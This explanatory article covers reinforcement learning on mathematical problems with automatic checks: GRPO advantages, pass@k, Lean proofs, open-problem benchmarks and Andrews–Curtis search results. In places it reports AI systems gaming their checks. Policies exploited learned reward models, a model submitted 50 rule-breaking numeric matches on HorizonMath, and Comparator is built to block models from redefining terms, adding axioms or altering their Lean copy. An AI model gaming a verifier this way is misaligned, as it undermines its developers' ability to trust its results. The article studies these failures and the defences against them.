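# Reinforcement learning on verifiable mathematical problems: how reward design and the cost of attempts decide which problems get solved

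## How a model is trained on problems with an automatic check

In reinforcement learning, a computer program attempts a task, receives a score for each attempt, and is adjusted so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. AI developers now use it on a large scale to train language models in mathematics, where a computer can often do the scoring by comparing a final answer with a known one or checking a proof line by line. If a model improves by repeating what passed a check, then the first problems it solves should be those that are easy to check, an idea the AI researcher Jason Wei has called the "verifier's law". Whether this holds also depends on how attempts are scored and how much each one costs, because a model that never succeeds has nothing to repeat, and every attempt costs money.

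### One training step

The *policy* is the model being trained, treated as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output. A *rollout* is one complete attempt by that model, from the prompt to the final answer or proof. The *verifier* is the program or other procedure that determines whether an attempt is correct or how good it is. The *reward* is the number assigned to the attempt. A *verifiable reward* is a reward that a program computes without a human judge or a learned model.

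The check can be very simple. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe training DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model had to give its final answer in a fixed format, for example inside a box, and a program compared that answer with the known solution. The model earned a separate reward for putting its reasoning between designated tags. The reward did not depend on the quality of the reasoning, so a correct answer scored the same whether the argument behind it was sound or faulty. Guo and colleagues deliberately avoided using learned models to score such tasks because they had seen policies find ways to earn high scores from those models without doing the task well.

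In each training step, the trainer draws a batch of questions, 32 in this case, and the policy produces a group of 16 rollouts for each. The verifier scores all 512 rollouts. The trainer compares each rollout's reward with its group's average, then adjusts the model's weights to make above-average rollouts more probable and below-average ones less so. The next step samples from the updated policy. Guo and colleagues ran 10,400 such steps, or about 5.3 million rollouts. At one minute per rollout, a person working nonstop would need about ten years to grade them all, which is the main reason the method depends on an automatic check.

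The comparison within the group has an exact form, the *group-relative advantage*. For rollout $i$ in a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, it is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

that is, the reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. The formula comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the training method around it as Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. Older methods trained a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect; the group average does that job for free. In that first version the rewards still came from a learned model. Guo and colleagues kept the formula and put a program in the learned model's place.

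Suppose the policy makes 8 rollouts on one question and 2 are correct, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. (Some programs use the sample standard deviation, which divides by 7 instead of 8, as *Residual Advantage* (2026) does. The advantages would then be +1.62 and −0.54.) If only 1 of the 8 had been correct, its advantage would have been +2.65; if 7 had been correct, each would have earned +0.38. A correct rollout therefore changes the model much more when the question is hard than when it is easy.

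When all 8 rollouts pass or all 8 fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. *Early Verdicts, Better Budgets* (Nomand, Voss and colleagues, 2026) calls such groups saturated. They become more common as the model's *success probability* on a question, written *p*, approaches zero or one. Extra terms in the reward can make rewards differ within such a group. *Residual Advantage* penalizes long correct answers, so eight correct rollouts of different lengths can earn different rewards, though eight wrong ones all score zero. The separate format reward in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training could also differ among wrong answers, but the model would then learn only where to put its tags.

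GRPO's basic form is a little crude because it gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout the same advantage, so the sound lines of a failed attempt lose probability along with the mistake. Two mechanisms limit the damage any one step can do. The first is clipping, which *DUET* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sets so that a step gains nothing extra from raising a good output's probability, or lowering a bad one's, by more than 20%. The second is a penalty that grows as the policy drifts away from an earlier copy of itself.

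Some papers change the formula. The recipe in *Architecture-Aware Reinforcement Learning Makes Sliding-Window Attention Competitive in Math Reasoning* (2026) divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch and drops groups whose rewards are all equal. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) subtracts the mean but does not divide by the group's standard deviation, because division hides how large a difference was. After division, rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 produce the same advantages as rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. This seldom matters with pass-or-fail rewards.

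### One attempt or a hundred

The usual measure is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* rollouts on a problem is correct. If the rollouts are independent and each is correct with probability $p$, it equals $1 - (1 - p)^k$. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will almost always fail the first time, but it has a 63% chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts.

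Over the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, average pass@1 on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest whose answers are numbers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But pass@1 can rise a lot while pass@100 barely changes. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) reports scores for a model with 7 billion parameters on programming problems. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 15.2% at pass@1, 42.3% at pass@10 and 52.2% at pass@100. After training with a basic algorithm, it scored 29.4%, 45.3% and 55.8%. Pass@1 nearly doubled, while pass@100 rose by 3.6 points, not much more than the later score's standard deviation of 3.0. The balance may differ in mathematics. Still, an open problem needs only one success, however many attempts fail first, so pass@*k* at a large *k* is the most relevant measure.

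### Formal proof and Lean

Comparing final answers works for contest questions with a numerical solution, but not for questions that ask for a proof. For those, the closest equivalent is a *formal proof*, written in a language that lets a computer check every step. Most AI work uses the language Lean. A user states a theorem in Lean and builds the proof step by step with commands called tactics. A small core program, the kernel, then checks that the result proves the stated theorem. Mathlib, a large shared library, supplies definitions and previously proved results.

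This kind of checking scales well to long proofs. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, in 17 million lines of Lean. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one independently written checker accepted the whole exported proof in under 28 minutes. A kernel can confirm only that the proof establishes the statement as written in Lean, not that the statement means what mathematicians intend. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) lists the statement's meaning as the first of four things to establish, and for this it relies on experts who had vetted Mathlib's wording.

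### Three uses of compute

When a news story reports that an AI system solved a problem "with reinforcement learning", the computing power may have gone into any of three things, which differ in how much computing power they need and the range of problems they can help solve.

Developers can train a model on many problems to build general skill, so that it does better on problems outside its training set. Examples include DeepSeek-R1-Zero and AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs in Lean. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how a language model translated about 1 million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million formal statements, many of them variants or imperfect translations, which AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove. AlphaProof learned through a tree search modelled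 on the game-playing program AlphaZero, without the group-relative formula, but its training signal was of the same type because it depended on whether Lean accepted a proof. The training took about 80,000 TPU days (a TPU is one of Google's AI chips).

Compute can also go into a single target problem, either by training a model on it or by evolving better candidate solutions. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, continued training an open-weight model on one problem for 50 steps of 512 rollouts, at around 500 dollars a run. They changed the training objective to favour the best rollouts over the average one, because one good solution is enough. The updated weights are usually discarded afterwards. *LADDER* (2025), which trains a model on easier variants of one hard integral, restores the original weights before the next question.

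Lastly, a trained model can search for a solution while its weights stay fixed, by making many attempts, exploring a tree of possible proof steps, or revising its work using the checker's feedback. *Eureka* (2026) describes a public service in which an open-weight model writes Lean proofs at 17 cents per problem on a university-level benchmark, including failed attempts. Generating text took 86% of the running time and Lean checking took 9%. Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern in training, where rollouts take most of the compute and the verifier takes far less. Checks like these are useful because they let the model try again, but they already take so little compute that making them faster would not save much.

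The line between working on one target and searching is blurred. AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, stores earlier candidates and asks a language model to improve on them. *Evolution Fine-Tuning* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) classes it as search because its weights never change. But its store of candidates improves on one particular problem, much as weights would. In practice, it may matter more whether later attempts can build on earlier ones.

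The results on one inequality suggest as much. The task is to construct a function that proves an upper bound on a certain constant, and the lower the bound, the better. The best human bound was 1.50973. With 25,600 independent attempts, the model that Yuksekgonul and colleagues used reached 1.51004, just short of the record. With the same number of attempts and training along the way, it reached 1.50287. But the trained model could also start from its own earlier solutions, which the independent attempts could not, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of training. An evolutionary search with the same model, fixed weights and the same number of attempts reached 1.50719, also better than the human record. In *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the original framework with training switched off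 and reached 1.505966, which closed more than half of the gap between independent attempts and training without changing the weights.

Liu and colleagues then let the fixed model keep written notes on what had worked, and got 1.502745, slightly better than training. Their method did better than training on all five mathematical tasks they tried and cut the computation by more than 80%. They took the scores for training from the earlier papers and did not rerun it, so the small margins deserve some caution. It seems safe to say that independent attempts at this budget could not beat the human record here, while several methods that accumulate progress could.

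A problem is *tractable* only relative to a model and a compute budget, meaning that the model can solve it with reasonable probability within that budget. AlphaProof shows this within one system, because Hubert and colleagues applied two methods to the same problems after general training: tree search, and training on variants of a single target problem.

| What AlphaProof did | Compute per problem | Past Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
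|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 2 TPU minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Tree search | 12 TPU hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants of the target | 50 TPU days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants of the target | 500 TPU days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The Olympiad column leaves out geometry. The Putnam is a contest for American and Canadian undergraduates. Roughly one Olympiad problem in seven went unsolved in a 12-hour search but was solved with the longest training on variants. The two budgets differ by a factor of a thousand, so the table doesn't show how far search alone would have gone on the same hardware.

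General training also affects the other two uses. As AlphaProof's main training went on, it needed far fewer search steps to reach a given solve rate. The final version solved about 30% of the past Olympiad problems with only 300 simulated steps each, a rate that earlier versions could not match even with vastly more steps. Lee and colleagues did the reverse, using experience from single targets to improve general skill. They collected about 156,000 records of search steps from 371 optimization tasks and trained small models mainly on the 61,802 in which the step had improved the solution, so that the models would not learn to imitate failed steps. Performance on 22 tasks outside the training set improved by 10.22% on average.

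At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof proved three of the five non-geometry problems, after two to three days of training on variants of each. The other two were both in combinatorics. AlphaProof was also weaker in combinatorics on past Olympiad problems. With training on variants, it solved 20.3% of the combinatorics problems, compared with 75.7% in number theory and 72.6% in algebra. Lean checks proofs in all three subjects the same way, so the presence of an automatic check cannot explain the gap.

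## Which mathematical problems a machine can check, and how well

Automatic checks vary a lot in quality. Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* lists five properties that make a task easy to verify:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes no more than a few seconds.
3. Scale: many checks can run at the same time.
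4. Low noise: the result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
5. Graded score: it is easy to rank many solutions to one problem by quality. (Wei calls this "continuous reward".)

According to Wei's law, the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how strongly the task has these properties, and AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify.

Sudoku has the first four properties. A program can confirm almost instantly that every row, column and box of a finished grid contains each digit once. Sudoku lacks the fifth, a graded score, because a grid is either right or wrong. A program could count the broken rules, but the count is a poor measure of progress because a grid that breaks only two may still need changes almost everywhere. Wei points out that most AI benchmarks also lack a graded score, and that averaging pass-or-fail results over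 many problems produces one. The average helps a developer who trains on thousands of problems, but it doesn't help with a single open problem that no attempt has solved, because it is then zero.

Wei gives adding two 900-digit numbers as an example of a task where checking is about as much work as solving, since the obvious way to check the sum is to do it again. Yet the task looks even more checkable by the five properties, because everyone agrees on the answer, a computer confirms it in far less than a second, and one could grade an attempt by its number of correct digits. The properties describe only the check, not how much more work it takes to find a solution. If finding one takes no more work than checking it, the verifier could have produced the answer itself.

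Wei's example of a problem with all five properties is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of side 1. A program can confirm that the small hexagons fit without overlapping and score the packing by the side length of the outer hexagon. The program can show that one packing is tighter than another, but showing that a packing is the tightest possible requires a proof. Wei predicts that AI will solve every solvable problem with all five properties within a few years. This is much more likely to come true if "solve" means beating the record than if it means finding the optimum and proving that it is optimal.

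### Known answers and witnesses

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training relied on the simplest check, a comparison with a known final answer. FrontierMath, a set of 350 expert-written problems from the research group Epoch AI, uses the same check. A correct final answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, according to Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026). The check costs almost nothing to run, and most of the expense is in getting experts to write hard problems and work out the answers. It can go wrong if the answer key is wrong, or if a model reaches the right answer by a faulty argument. It also can't be used on open problems, because somebody must already know the answer.

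Some open problems can be settled by checking a concrete object, called a *witness*. A Hadamard matrix, for example, is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. In August 2026, Levent Alpöge, who had worked with two other people and Claude, announced on X a Hadamard matrix with 668 rows, a size for which no example was known. Some mathematicians disliked this kind of announcement, where "the tweet basically is the mathematical object", as *New Hadamard matrices* (2026) puts it. But anyone can check the matrix without knowing how the team found it. A laptop can compare all 222,778 pairs of rows in about a second.

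In mathematics, answers are often easier to check than to find. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit primes and asking someone else to recover them from the product. Checking the answer takes one multiplication, but finding it is so hard that much of the internet's security has depended on that difficulty. Proving that a large number is prime can also take a lot of computation, but it can produce a certificate that others can verify quickly.

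A witness usually settles a question in only one direction. In a Latin square of order 10, each of ten symbols appears once in every row and every column of a 10-by-10 grid. Two such squares are orthogonal if laying one over the other produces each of the 100 possible ordered pairs exactly once. Nobody knows whether there are three squares of this size that are all orthogonal to one another. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) includes this question in HorizonMath, a benchmark of mostly unsolved problems. If a model produces three such squares, a program can confirm them immediately, which settles the question. A million failed attempts would leave open whether the squares don't exist or are just very hard to find. Showing that they don't exist would take an exhaustive search or a proof of impossibility. A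 few types of problem have certificates that no solution exists, but these are harder to obtain.

Many conjectures cannot be proved or refuted by a single example. In 1931, Paul Erdős asked about sets of *n* positive integers whose subsets all have different sums. The conjecture is that the largest member must be at least some fixed positive multiple of $2^n$. No single set can refute this, because one can always choose a smaller multiple that the set satisfies. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture in 2026 by proving that every such multiple fails for some set. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the proof gives no information about how large *n* has to be before a given multiple fails. The result is a counterexample in a sense, but it provides no object that a simple program could test.

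A set of results that OpenAI released in October 2026 gives a rough idea of what share of open problems witnesses can settle. It covered 372 open problems, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 78 counterexamples among them, or 21%. The problems are not a random sample of mathematics, some of the counterexamples may also need a long proof, and some positive results may rest on a checkable construction. Still, witnesses can probably settle only a minority of open problems.

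### Matching digits

Sometimes the unknown is a formula. Mathematicians can compute a constant to hundreds of digits without knowing an exact expression for it, and a program can then compare a proposed expression with those digits. One constant in HorizonMath comes from a calculation in physics:

$$I_0 = \int_0^1 \frac{4\sqrt{2}\,(1+\sqrt{t})}{\pi\,(1+t)^3}\,\bigl[\,2E(t) - (1-t)\,K(t)\,\bigr]\,dt \approx 1.77425$$

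Here *K* and *E* are standard functions called complete elliptic integrals. The paper that introduced the constant gave no closed form, meaning a finite expression in familiar functions. GPT-5.4 Pro proposed

$$I_0 = \frac{\Gamma(1/4)^2}{8\sqrt{\pi}} + \frac{\Gamma(3/4)^2}{\sqrt{\pi}}$$

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. The two sides agree to 140 digits. HorizonMath requires only 20, or fewer if the reference value itself is less certain.

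A fraction with ten digits above and below the line can match almost any number of this size to about 20 digits without explaining anything, so the significance of such a match depends on how the model found it. Wang and colleagues therefore show the model at most five significant figures and forbid tricks such as typing in the decimal value or running a numerical integration. A language model screens the answers for violations. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, produced 10 answers that passed and 50 that matched numerically but broke the rules, so its score would have been six times as high without the screen. The screening model can wrongly accept or reject an answer, so this kind of check isn't fully mechanical.

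These problems take fairly little work to set up. In *HorizonMath*, Wang, Motwani and colleagues ask contributors for either a script that computes the constant to at least 50 digits or a reliable published value. But the method works only for questions whose answer is a number or formula, and a match is strong evidence for a conjecture but doesn't prove it. For $I_0$, Wang and colleagues also give a derivation.

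### Formal proof

A formal proof can settle far more types of question, including general statements about infinitely many objects. Someone must first write the question in Lean, which may take only a few lines if Mathlib already has the definitions. Checking a proof takes much less work than finding one. The main risk is misformalization, where the Lean statement differs in meaning from the original question. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of OpenAI's 372 results came with a complete Lean proof, but four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. The share that Lean can check is probably higher, since others could formalize more of the results later.

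Factoring shows how a numerical test differs from a formal proof. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* suggests a test in which a program must factor very large integers within a time limit. Success would establish practical speed and almost certainly mean a breakthrough, but it would prove nothing about all integers. Rousseau (2026), in *Deterministic Factoring in Time $N^{o(1)}$*, proved in Lean that a deterministic method finds the smallest prime factor of every number *N* in a number of steps that grows more slowly than any fixed power of *N*. A reader has to understand only a 13-line statement, while the computer checks a proof of about 35,000 lines. However, the theorem puts no limit on the constants involved, so the method may be useless for any number that people want to factor.

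### Benchmarks of open problems

HorizonMath checks answers using witnesses and matching digits. Its first release, in March 2026, had 101 problems: 59 required a match with a computed value, 33 an improvement on a published record, and 9 an object that nobody had found. Ten of the 101 already had solutions and served to calibrate the test. The current version has 113 problems. The best model that Wang and colleagues tested, GPT-5.6 Sol at its maximum setting, solved 13 of them, including 6 that had been unsolved. Experts confirmed all six solutions, of which four were closed forms and two were improved bounds.

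FrontierMath: Open Problems, from Epoch AI, uses a separate verifier for each problem. Mathematicians who contribute a problem must supply its history, a precise prompt, and a verifier with test cases. Epoch tests each verifier on variants of the problem that have known solutions. According to 3Blue1Brown, a mathematics education site that carries the terms for contributors, the pay depends mostly on how complex the verifier is.

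Some problems in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, whose pilot version of 14 problems came out in January 2026, ask for a construction that works for every positive integer. No program can test every case, so the model must submit an algorithm. The verifier runs it on integers for which nobody knows a construction and which are too large for brute-force search. Passing is strong evidence of a general solution, but not a proof.

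The changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* shows how hard it is to write good verifiers. On July 31, 2026, Epoch expanded the benchmark to 50 problems and removed two because their verifiers would not recognize correct solutions reliably enough. One asked for an algorithm to decide whether changing a single crossing can untie a given knot. Epoch had presented this problem in the pilot as an example of a possible breakthrough. In September, Epoch removed another problem because it was no longer confident that a counterexample small enough for the verifier existed.

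Epoch also expects some of the remaining problems to have no solution of the required form. It combines very rough guesses about each problem to estimate that this is true of at least 10% and probably less than 40% of them. With 50 problems, that would be between 5 and 20 that no model could ever pass. Epoch left out problems that mathematicians generally agree have no solution, but kept important ones where opinion is unsettled. A low score is therefore hard to interpret, and nobody will know when AI has solved every solvable problem.

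By August 2026 two of the best-known problems had been solved. One was to find a Hadamard matrix with 668 rows, which Epoch provisionally marked as solved by AI. The other was to find a polynomial whose symmetries form the group M23. Epoch first credited that solution to humans, because the authors could not separate their own reasoning from the AI's, and in September it introduced a "human + AI" label for cases in which AI was instrumental but not autonomous. A verifier cannot determine who deserves credit for a solution or whether the problem was worth solving. In *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, Epoch AI celebrated the solution of a problem that two mathematicians had failed to solve since 2019, but it later dropped the problem as not notable enough.

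### The case for requiring Lean proofs

Adamczewski and Bloom designed FrontierMath Erdős as an alternative to these two benchmarks. They object mainly that most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement and so cannot appear in a witness-based benchmark. Dan Romik, a mathematician on the board that selected FrontierMath: Open Problems, says in the board's comments in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* that the format would suit a disproof of the Riemann hypothesis but not a proof.

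They also object that passing such a check may be only evidence rather than proof, that the check's reliability depends on custom code and filters, and that the task is impossible if the object sought doesn't exist. In their benchmark, a model gets the conjecture as a Lean statement and may prove either the statement or its negation, so the task is still possible when the conjecture is false. It would be impossible only if the conjecture could be neither proved nor disproved from Lean's axioms.

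The benchmark includes the Hadwiger–Nelson problem, which asks how many colours it takes to colour the plane so that no two points at distance 1 share a colour. The answer is 5, 6 or 7, and the benchmark has a separate conjecture for each. A finite set of points that cannot be coloured this way with five colours would rule out 5. No finite set of points could show that six colours are enough for the whole plane, but a formal proof could settle whether they are.

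Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose the 68 conjectures for their interest and difficulty from 652 problems open in August 2026. By October 29, people and AI systems had solved 17 of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

Comparator, a separate program from the organization that develops Lean, checks each submission. It runs in its own container, which the model cannot access, and receives only the model's Lean source, so a model cannot cheat by altering its own copy of Lean or Mathlib. Comparator confirms that the submitted theorem is identical to the trusted statement and that the definitions it depends on have not changed, since a model could otherwise redefine a term to make the conjecture trivial. It also rejects extra axioms, which would let a model assume the result, and replays the whole proof through Lean's kernel.

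The statements still depend on people. AI translated 18 of the 68 into Lean, and Bloom reviewed those translations. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) warns that the translations may still contain errors and that Lean surely has bugs. Epoch nevertheless expects false acceptances to be very rare.

The bigger drawback is that a model may find a correct argument and still fail. Mathlib must contain the definitions needed to state a conjecture, or they must be short enough to add, and the proof may rely on known theorems that the library lacks. An OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős question, the unit distance problem, took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to build up one deep theorem from scratch. Adamczewski and Bloom accept that their scores may substantially understate mathematical ability for this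 reason. They also give no credit for showing that a conjecture would imply a famous open problem, although mathematicians often consider a question closed after such a result.

Epoch had avoided Lean in FrontierMath: Open Problems partly because it wanted to measure mathematical ability separately from skill at formalization. Bloom, who also sat on that benchmark's board, made the same point there, adding that in many areas formalizing an argument is much harder than finding it. Using both formats seems reasonable, because a witness lets a model find an answer by any means, while a Lean proof takes more work for each answer but covers many more questions.

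### Making problems checkable

People can make a problem easier to check by doing some of the work in advance. Wei's examples are an answer key for a mathematics contest and a good set of test cases for a programming task. Once someone has written these, checking each later attempt takes little work. For an open problem, where no answer key is possible, people can write a formal statement or a verifier instead. Adamczewski and Bloom took 50 of their 68 statements from Formal Conjectures, a public library that Google DeepMind maintains.

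AI is reducing the work this preparation takes. Wang and colleagues used AI agents to compile a long list of candidate problems, which human experts then narrowed down. Missing library results are also becoming less of an obstacle. Nature's *Anthropic AI ‘formalizes’ proof of Fermat’s last theorem in just 11 days* (2026) reports that Claude produced a computer-checked proof of the theorem that is 13 million lines long. If other people can reuse such proofs, they can cite theorems they would otherwise have to formalize themselves. So a problem that is impractical to check today may become practical once someone has done the groundwork, even if the mathematics hasn't changed.

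Some open questions must be reformulated, not just translated, before a program can check them. Daniel Litt, another member of the board for FrontierMath: Open Problems, writes that this involves interesting mathematics of its own, and encourages colleagues to try it with their favourite conjectures. Producing formal statements in bulk is much easier, but mathematicians may not care about those statements. *OEIS Open* (2026) tests models on 492 conjectures that AI translated into Lean from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences, and acknowledges that current data cannot reliably show how much interest mathematicians have taken in them.

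## When successes are too rare to learn from

The group-relative method learns only from groups in which some rollouts pass and others fail, so even a perfect, free automatic check can be useless for training. How often a group contains both passes and failures depends on the success probability *p* and the group size *G*.

Take a binary reward, which says only pass or fail, and assume that the rollouts are independent. Each one fails with probability $1-p$, so all $G$ fail with probability $(1-p)^G$, and all $G$ pass with probability $p^G$. Every other group contains at least one pass and one failure, so the chance of a mixed group is

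$$1-(1-p)^G-p^G$$

With groups of 8, the chance of a mixed group is about 0.99 at *p* = 0.5, 0.077 at *p* = 0.01 and 0.0008 at *p* = 0.0001. For small *p* this chance is close to *Gp*, so at *p* = 0.0001 the trainer needs about 1,250 groups, or 10,000 rollouts, to get one mixed group. Larger groups don't help much, because a group of 80 is about ten times as likely to be mixed but takes ten times as many rollouts. If *p* were one in a billion, using all 5.3 million rollouts of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training on that one problem would have given about a 0.5% chance of at least one success.

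The formula is symmetric, so a problem with *p* = 0.99 produces mixed groups as rarely as one with *p* = 0.01. The average success rate over a training set can therefore be misleading. If *p* is 0.5 on every problem, 99% of groups are mixed. If *p* is 1 on half of the problems and 0 on the other half, the average is the same but no group is mixed. A well-studied question in group theory is close to the second case.

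### The Andrews–Curtis conjecture

A *presentation* describes a group with a list of generators and a list of relators. The generators are letters such as *x* and *y*, and the relators are words made of these letters and their inverses. A letter next to its own inverse cancels. The presentation sets each relator equal to the identity, the element that changes nothing. In ⟨*x*, *y* | *yx*, *y*⟩, the relators are *yx* and *y*. Since *y* equals the identity, *yx* reduces to *x*, so *x* equals the identity too. Every word then equals the identity, so the group is *trivial*, meaning it has only one element. The presentation is also *balanced*, meaning it has as many relators as generators.

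In 1965 James Andrews and Morton Curtis conjectured that three moves are enough to turn every balanced presentation of the trivial group into the simplest one, ⟨*x*, *y* | *x*, *y*⟩ in the case of two generators:

- replace a relator with its inverse;
- multiply a relator by another relator;
- conjugate a relator, which means putting a word in front of it and that word's inverse behind it.

Four moves are enough to turn ⟨*x*, *y* | *yx*, *y*⟩ into ⟨*x*, *y* | *x*, *y*⟩. Conjugating *yx* by $y^{-1}$ gives $y^{-1}(yx)y = xy$. Inverting the second relator gives $y^{-1}$. Multiplying the first relator by the second then gives $xyy^{-1} = x$. Inverting the second relator again restores *y*.

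Nobody has found such a sequence for the presentation AK(3), which the mathematicians Akbulut and Kirby proposed as a possible counterexample:

$$\langle x, y \mid x^3 = y^4,\ xyx = yxy \rangle$$

An equation here is shorthand for a relator. The two relators have 13 letters in total, which is called the *length* of the presentation. Mathematicians have proved that the moves can simplify every two-generator case of length 12 or less.

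A solution is a list of moves, and checking it means carrying them out. *Machine-checkable equivalence certificates at the length-14 Andrews-Curtis frontier* (Carreras, 2026) gives lists of up to 155 elementary moves that turn some hard presentations into others. A small program replays each list in under a second.

Finding a list of moves that solves a presentation is much harder than checking one. With 12 possible moves at each step, there are about 4 × 10²¹ sequences of 20 moves, and a solution may need far more than 20. As Shehper, Medina-Mardones and colleagues (2025) explain in *What Makes Math Problems Hard for Reinforcement Learning*, the mathematicians Bridson and Lishak found presentations whose solutions are all extremely long. For one of length *k*, the number of moves is at least roughly $\Delta(\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor)$, where $\Delta(0) = 2$ and $\Delta(j) = 2^{\Delta(j-1)}$.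 For length 13, this minimum is about 65,536 moves. For length 16, it is a number with nearly 20,000 digits, so nobody could write out the list to check it. AK(3) is not among the presentations that Bridson and Lishak studied, so it may have a much shorter solution or none. But their result makes decades of failed searches weaker evidence that AK(3) is a counterexample.

### What search and learning solved

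Shehper and colleagues tested several methods on 1,190 presentations from the Miller–Schupp family of possible counterexamples. Each has generators *x* and *y* and two relators, written here as the equations $x^{-1}y^n x = y^{n+1}$ and $x = w$, where *w* is a word in which the exponents of *x* add up to zero. They took every *n* from 1 to 7 and words of up to 7 letters. Removing duplicates left 170 presentations for each *n*.

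Breadth-first search, which tries all short sequences of moves before any longer ones, solved 278 of the 1,190 problems when limited to visiting a million presentations per problem. Greedy search, which always continues from the shortest presentation it has found, solved 533 with the same limit.

The reinforcement learning agent was a small neural network that chose one move at a time. It earned 1,000 points for reaching the trivial presentation. Every other step cost it as many points as the new presentation had letters, up to a maximum of 10. This looks like partial credit, but the penalty is the same for every presentation of length 10 or more, and mathematicians already know that every two-generator case below that length is solvable. On a hard case, then, the agent gets no sign of progress until the hard part is over. (The agent learned with Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, one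 of the older methods with a second network, so the mixed-group formula doesn't apply exactly. But an agent whose attempts all earn the minimum still has no reason to prefer one over another.)

The agent solved 431 presentations when each attempt could last 200 moves, and 402 when it could last 400. With a limit of 2,000 moves, it had solved only 219 when Shehper and colleagues stopped the run, before training had converged. A longer limit allows longer solutions but makes it harder to work out which moves led to a success. Greedy search had already solved every presentation the agent solved with the 200-move and 400-move limits.

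Raising the limit in stages, from 200 moves to 1,200, worked better on the hardest cases. The agent could learn from short solutions first, and it then solved two presentations that greedy search had missed. After Shehper and colleagues deleted stretches of moves that had no effect, the two solutions were 195 and 381 moves long.

Difficulty varied widely across the set. Greedy search solved every presentation with *n* = 1 and every presentation shorter than 14 letters, and its success rate fell steadily as *n* rose. Most of its solutions never passed through a presentation longer than the starting one, and the largest increase was 5 letters. The agent's two new solutions started at 17 and 19 letters and grew to 29 and 30 before they shrank. Greedy search tends to run out of budget before it tries such detours. Presentations that look alike can also differ in difficulty. One of the two that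 the agent solved differs by a single letter from a presentation equivalent to AK(3), which remains unsolved.

The broadest mathematical results came from people who studied what the searches had found. Because greedy search had solved every case with *n* = 1, Shehper and colleagues looked for a general argument and proved that the moves work for *n* = 1 and every possible *w*. They also resolved two more infinite families. A greedy search shortened AK(5) from 17 letters to 16, and by examining its moves they found how to shorten AK(*n*) from 2*n* + 7 letters to *n* + 11 for every *n* of 5 or more. The agent itself added two presentations to the list of resolved counterexamples.

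### Two humps with little between them

*The Two-Hump Problem* (Fagan, Tarquini and colleagues, 2026), which shares four authors with the first paper, began by changing the moves. It used substitutions, an example of what the paper calls supermoves. A substitution treats each relator as a ring of letters, cuts both rings open and joins them where at least one pair of letters cancels. One substitution replaces several elementary moves. Greedy search with substitutions matched the earlier result after visiting only 614 presentations per problem, about 1,600 times fewer than the million needed before.

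| Method | Limit on presentations visited | Solved, out of 1,190 |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy search, elementary moves | 1 million | 533 |
| Greedy search, substitutions | 614 | 533 |
| Greedy search, substitutions | 10,000 | 604 |
| Greedy search, substitutions | 100,000 | 634 |
| Greedy search, substitutions | 1 million | 640 |
| Greedy search, substitutions | 10 million | 640 |

About half of the presentations were fairly easy. Raising the limit from 10,000 to a million solved only 36 more, or 3% of the set, and raising it to 10 million solved no more, leaving 550 unsolved. Fagan and colleagues call this a two-hump distribution, with one hump of easy problems, another of practically impossible ones, and very few in between.

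Raising the search limit tenfold solved nothing more. This is better evidence than the second hump itself, which could come from stopping too early, since any search with a limit leaves unsolved cases at the end. The pattern also appears outside the Miller–Schupp family. Fagan and colleagues enumerated 213,946 balanced presentations of the trivial group with lengths up to 19 and solved 125,192 of them within 10 million steps. Half of the solved ones took 51 steps or fewer, and only 1,007 took between 5,000 and 10,000.

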